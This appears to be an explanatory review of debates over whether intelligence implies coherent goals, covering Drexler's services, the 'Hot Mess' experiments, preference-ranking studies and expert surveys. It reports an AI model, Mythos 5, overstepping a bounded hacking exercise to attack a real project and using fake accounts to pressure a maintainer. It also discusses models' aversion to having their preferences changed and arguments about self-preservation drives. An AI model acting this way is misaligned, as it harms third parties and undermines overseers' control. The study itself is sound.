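Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that there is a pressure towards goals. A delivery agent might mostly care about parcels arriving but also have some habits that delay them. Those habits interfere with what it mostly cares about, so it has a reason to get rid of them. The pressure works only on a system that already cares to some extent about outcomes, so it gives the twitching robot no reason to stop.

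Training may provide that starting point. If a developer grades a delivery system by how many parcels arrive, versions that go round in circles get low marks and training removes the tendency. This is a strong reason to expect systems trained on results to behave as though they cared about results. Shah can accept this argument, however, because it relies on how people train machines, not on what intelligence requires. The coherence theorems describe how a system that cares about outcomes should choose between risky options, but they do not show whether a particular system cares about outcomes.

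### Drexler's bounded services

If intelligence doesn't require a goal, people might get the benefits of very capable AI without building an agent that pursues long-term goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, another propose designs for a bridge, and a third check those designs for safety. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including developing better AI, but no single system would need a lasting goal about the whole world.

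Drexler's proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since he denies that people need to build anything like a paperclip maximiser, not that one could exist. The proposal also doesn't require the services to be weak. A bridge-designing service could be far better than any human engineer and still stop when it had produced its designs.

Drexler was partly right. Companies sell AI as a service, customers give it particular tasks, and a model usually stops when it finishes. Developers can also run many copies of a model on separate parts of a job and use some to check the others. But he expected more specialisation than has happened. The leading systems are general models that can translate, write software and do research, and customers increasingly let them work for hours or days without supervision. A service that can choose its own intermediate steps for that long is hard to distinguish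 from an agent.

Giving a system a bounded task also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those bounds. Drexler would probably have considered the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise a suitable task for a service, but Claude Mythos 5 went beyond it and attacked a real software project. Stricter limits on what the system could reach would have prevented the attack. Drexler's approach therefore still looks useful as advice on building and restricting AI systems, but his prediction that people would have little reason to build general agents has held up less well.

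### Asking people how coherent intelligent things are

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, suspected that intelligence makes an agent's actions less likely to fit together, or be coherent in the everyday sense. He observed that humans seem to be the cleverest animals but constantly undermine their own plans. He called this the "hot mess" theory of intelligence and tested it by asking scientists he knew for their opinions.

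Four of Sohl-Dickstein's participants listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Coherence meant how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing a single fixed utility function or a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and he randomised the list order for each rater.

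Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the raters tended to judge the more intelligent entities less coherent. They also judged AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But they agreed far more closely about intelligence than about coherence, which suggests that they understood coherence in different ways. For example, one rater might call someone who skilfully pursues five unrelated hobbies incoherent because her behaviour doesn't fit a single goal, while another might call her coherent because she isn't undermining herself.

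Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot study and listed several weaknesses. People may find a crow's behaviour less coherent than a sea anemone's only because they understand less of what the crow is doing. A more intelligent system could also be less coherent and still more effective. He suggested that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction that a system applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30. The second system could therefore be more dangerous despite being less coherent.

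### The "hot mess" experiments

Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues later used experiments instead of opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they gave AI models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and checked whether the models failed in the same way each time. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would want to survive.

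The researchers divided each model's error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

In the software tasks, a program either passes a test or fails it. Suppose a model's programs pass a certain test in 24 of 30 attempts, or 80%. The total error is 0.2, of which bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the incoherence is 80%. If they pass in only 3 of 30 attempts, the error is 0.9, bias² is 0.81 and variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 10%. On a single test, the incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it rises as the model gets better at passing that test.

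The measure is more informative across several tests. Two models can each pass half of the time overall but differ in incoherence. A model that always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second has an incoherence of 0%, while a model that passes each test in half of its attempts has an incoherence of 50%.

The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. Among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones had less consistent errors, even though they were about as accurate. Longer reasoning may still not be the cause, because uncertainty may lead a model both to reason for longer and to give varying answers. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every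 model except Sonnet 4.

Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that these networks learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

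The paper predicts that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the measure provides little evidence for this. A model that almost never makes a mistake could have an incoherence near 100% if its few mistakes varied, and it might still pursue a goal very effectively. The objection also notes that the bias in the experiment with small networks came from a lack of ability, whereas misalignment concerns what a system tries to do. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing term for what they measured and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent".

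A commenter on the critique offered a better defence of the study. A competent machine with the wrong goal should usually achieve that goal, so it should fail in the same way each time. If a model's failures vary, that is some evidence that no such goal is causing them. This argument is reasonable within limits, but a model answering science questions has little opportunity to pursue anything else. The researchers could measure bias only where they already knew the right answer, and they acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and newer models complete much longer tasks.

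### Whether models' preferences fit a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for circular preferences like the traveller's. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these events and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

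The researchers next picked sets of three events and checked whether a model's preferences went in a circle. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of these sets would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices form a circle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. The larger models came closer to expected utility in their preferences between gambles and tended to value some events as means to others.

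Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the preferences affect more than the choice between two letters, though the models named something else in a large minority of cases.

Larger models' utilities were also more alike. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, so it may not be evidence that intelligent minds come to share the same goals. The larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, as Omohundro would predict from his argument about the AI that loves books. The researchers add that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

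The study shows that larger models express preferences with a consistent structure, but not that they act to bring about what they say they prefer. A person can consistently rank the countries they would like to visit without ever trying to visit them.

### Why the results seem to conflict

More capable systems appear less coherent in Sohl-Dickstein's survey but more coherent in the study of preferences. The results of the "hot mess" experiments fall somewhere in between. Most of the conflict disappears once it is clear what "coherent" means in each study.

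| Study | What it compared | What counted as coherent | How more capable systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | Opinions about 60 entities | Behaviour that fits a consistent set of goals | Less coherent |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at the same task | Failing in the same way each time | Mixed, depending on the task |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between pairs of events | Choices that fit one ranking | More coherent |

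A system can be coherent in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose a hiker knows which mountains she wants to climb, but loses her way at a different place each time she attempts a long route. She would seem coherent to Mazeika and colleagues, who look at preferences, but not to Hägele and colleagues, who look at whether failures are consistent. Task length matters too, because small errors can accumulate over hundreds of actions, while a model that answers with one letter has little chance to go wrong.

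None of the studies directly measured steering. A system that steers towards an outcome should find another way to reach it when somebody blocks the first, which Herbert could not do. Some current models behave as though they can. When Mythos 5 needed a maintainer to accept its malicious code, it created fake accounts to pressure him. That looks like steering, but only towards the goal of one exercise. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep the same goal across tasks, and a model could be very good at completing the tasks it was given without having such a goal.

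## How far agreement reached: reviews, surveys and changing points of dispute

There is little direct evidence that AI researchers agreed on the orthogonality thesis, and most of it comes from literature reviews and from surveys about related ideas. The thesis can seem settled because researchers who argue about whether capable machines will have lasting goals often assume that those goals could be almost anything.

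### The thesis in technical reviews

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea. They introduce the orthogonality thesis near the beginning, right after the Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence. They infer from it that designers must give an AI goals that the designers approve of, because "Beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter."

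Everitt, Lea and Hutter treat several other questions as open. They present objections to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, along with replies, and find little consensus on whether or when human-level AI will arrive. They also discuss alternative views of advanced AI, including Drexler's suggestion that it need not be an agent, but not the view that intelligent machines would become moral. The review shows only that three researchers thought the thesis needed no defence, not that everyone accepted it. One of the three, Hutter, had helped to define intelligence as success at achieving goals.

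In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay also call the thesis the "starting point for discussing AI goal structures". They add that it is "not a free orthogonality", because a system's goal affects which abilities it needs. For example, a program that finds a family's most memorable photographs needs computer vision but not algebra. The qualification is mild, because a general intelligence would have both abilities.

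Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) are more cautious in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They call the thesis the cornerstone of Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could threaten humanity, but discuss what follows "if it is correct". They also note that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight. However, they say that if the thesis is correct, people should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and how well its goals match human values. The thesis doesn't imply this, since it could be true even if more intelligent machines were usually better aligned, perhaps because they understood their instructions better.

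People who review the AI safety literature have usually chosen to work on the subject, so their assumptions may not be typical of AI researchers. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) describes AI practitioners as "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem" or apparently indifferent to it. It partly blames this on the alignment literature, which it says confuses different kinds of catastrophe. This description is an impression, not a survey result, and it concerns alignment in general rather than orthogonality.

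### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. Katja Grace, who defended a weak version of the coherence argument, leads the surveys. The first, in 2016, received 352 responses from people who had presented work at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts sent almost the same questions to about 4,271 researchers who had published at those conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to 18,459 researchers who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

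The surveys asked some respondents about an argument by Stuart Russell. In the passage they read, Russell says the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions with high expected utility. He identifies two problems. The machine's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because doing so helps it complete its task.

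Russell adds that when a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, suppose a system that runs a factory is told to make as many bolts as possible. If every extra thousand litres of river water lets it make one more bolt, it will keep pumping until the river is dry or the pumps reach their limit. Its objective doesn't include the fish, so even a tiny gain in bolts outweighs killing them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

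The main question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Respondents chose one of five answers, ranging from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". They also rated how hard the problem was compared with other problems in AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the whole survey | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Very important problem | 37% | 41% |
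| Among the most important in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 57% | 57% |

In 2022, 82% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, including 24% who called it moderately important. Only 4% said it wasn't a real problem. Respondents were less convinced that anyone should work on it yet. While 27% thought such work was more valuable than work on other AI problems, 40% thought it was less valuable. These answers are compatible, since a problem can be important but still too far off for useful work.

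The share of survey respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But the surveys' broad definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret, so respondents could support it without having any view about superintelligence.

These results don't necessarily contradict the complaint that practitioners ignored alignment. A researcher may not think about Russell's argument for years and still find it important when asked about it in a survey. In 2023, about 55% of the 671 people who answered another question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

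### Why agreeing with Russell is different from accepting orthogonality

Russell's argument depends on something like orthogonality, because a mistake in a machine's utility function would matter much less if every sufficiently capable machine corrected it. Anyone sure of such moral convergence should therefore find the argument weak, so the 82% figure suggests that few of the researchers who answered in 2022 were sure of convergence.

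But a respondent could accept one idea and reject the other. Someone might expect a superintelligence to become good but still worry that a less capable machine, such as one that allocates hospital budgets, could do great harm with a badly chosen objective. Someone else might accept the orthogonality thesis but consider Russell's problem unimportant because engineers would test their machines and correct the objectives, as LeCun and Pinker expected.

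Respondents could also think the argument pointed to an important problem without accepting every step. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Over 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They considered taking actions to gain power the least likely trait, and it was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. This seems to conflict with Russell's claim that any sufficiently capable system will acquire resources, though respondents may have doubted that the systems of 2043 would be capable enough.

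Small changes in wording can also greatly change survey answers. The combined 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. If researchers' answers depend this much on wording, their opinion of Russell's paragraph is a poor guide to what they would say about Bostrom's thesis. Russell's paragraph also presented only one side of the argument.

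### How many experts know the basic concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

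| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

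Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. He did not ask about the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom presented both ideas in the same paper, so it would be surprising if many more of these experts knew about orthogonality. Many of them probably had no considered opinion on it, so it would be misleading to count them on either side.

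Field asked respondents to assess nine statements, two of which mentioned goals or drives. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. The second statement describes something close to instrumental convergence. A person could agree or disagree with either statement and still accept the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

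One of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", and explained that current language models have broad understanding but no motives of their own. This is closer to Samuel's view that a machine has no will than to Bostrom's thesis, despite the similar wording, so anyone using the word "orthogonal" in a survey would need to explain it.

Neither Field's survey nor the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 included a direct question about whether a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal or whether intelligence would make it moral.

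Field suggests that experts who doubt the risks may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them. Among respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew the concept were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the concepts best and were the most worried.

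Field also tested whether reading about the risks changed people's minds. He assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including an extract from the essay by Russell that AI Impacts had used. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had an effect. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the change might have been larger, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

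### Whether the dispute moved on

In November 2021, Yudkowsky recalled that people he argued with used to get stuck on the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, or whether superintelligence was possible. He said most people close to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, now disagreed with him about other things.

He was commenting on a long discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose doubts fit this description. Ngo suggested that people might build machines that understood the world much better than humans do but were less inclined to act on it. He also thought a machine might become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. He didn't argue that a clever machine would become good.

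Many of the critics discussed earlier had moved on in the same way. Shah and Drexler questioned whether intelligence requires goals, and Taylor questioned whether a mind would keep its goals as it became more intelligent. The change Yudkowsky noticed was real among the people he was describing, but the older dispute continued elsewhere. Müller and Cannon published their objection to the thesis in the same year as Yudkowsky's remark, and Heylighen published his own in August 2026.

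He makes a bolder claim on Arbital. Among people who have "seriously delved into these issues" and know the more advanced arguments, he knows of no one who thinks that any sufficiently capable AI would automatically adopt goals friendly to humans. He also knows of no one in this group who still believes that what is right must motivate every being that understands it.

Petersen is nearly a counterexample to the first claim, but he thought his own conclusion was less than 50% likely to be right. Waser was more confident, but he predicted that machines would behave cooperatively, not that their final goals would be friendly. Müller and Cannon doubt that the thesis applies to general intelligence, but they don't predict that machines will be kind. Heylighen's boldest prediction is about language models, not every possible design.

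These cases don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about automatic friendliness, mainly because the claim is narrow. It doesn't follow that well-informed people accept the strong form of the thesis. Christiano, for example, didn't expect machines to become good by themselves, but he still doubted the strong form.

The claim also depends on who counts as informed. A philosopher like Parfit, who spent much of his career on what people have reason to do, would not qualify without also studying the technical arguments about AI, while a programmer who had read those arguments might qualify without knowing much about ethics. This standard is lopsided, because the belief that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it is a claim about ethics as well as about machines.

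### Who goes on to study the thesis

People who find a thesis convincing are more likely to study it closely, which can make agreement among specialists look more impressive than it is. Suppose 100 researchers hear a talk about orthogonality and 50 accept the thesis. Forty of those 50 then read the advanced arguments, but only five of the doubters do. If the reading changes nobody's mind, 40 of the 45 readers, or 89%, accept the thesis.

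Counting published criticisms could also make opposition to the thesis look more common than it is. Researchers who reject the thesis may want to explain why, while those who accept it have little reason to write a paper about it.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit a similar bias by keeping their survey invitations vague and paying participants. They still could not tell whether thinking about AI makes people worried or worry makes people think about AI. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them.

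The paper also contains a more dramatic comparison that is probably wrong. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also reports a median of 5% for both groups. If that median is correct, at least half of each group answered 5% or less, so the 71% figure can't be right.

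Specialists can be right even if people who already agree with an idea are more likely to specialize in it. Most people who study evolution closely accept it, mainly because the evidence is good. People who changed their minds, as Yudkowsky did about moral convergence, are more informative than people who agreed from the start. But close study doesn't always lead to full agreement. Taylor, for example, came to doubt orthogonality despite having worked at MIRI.
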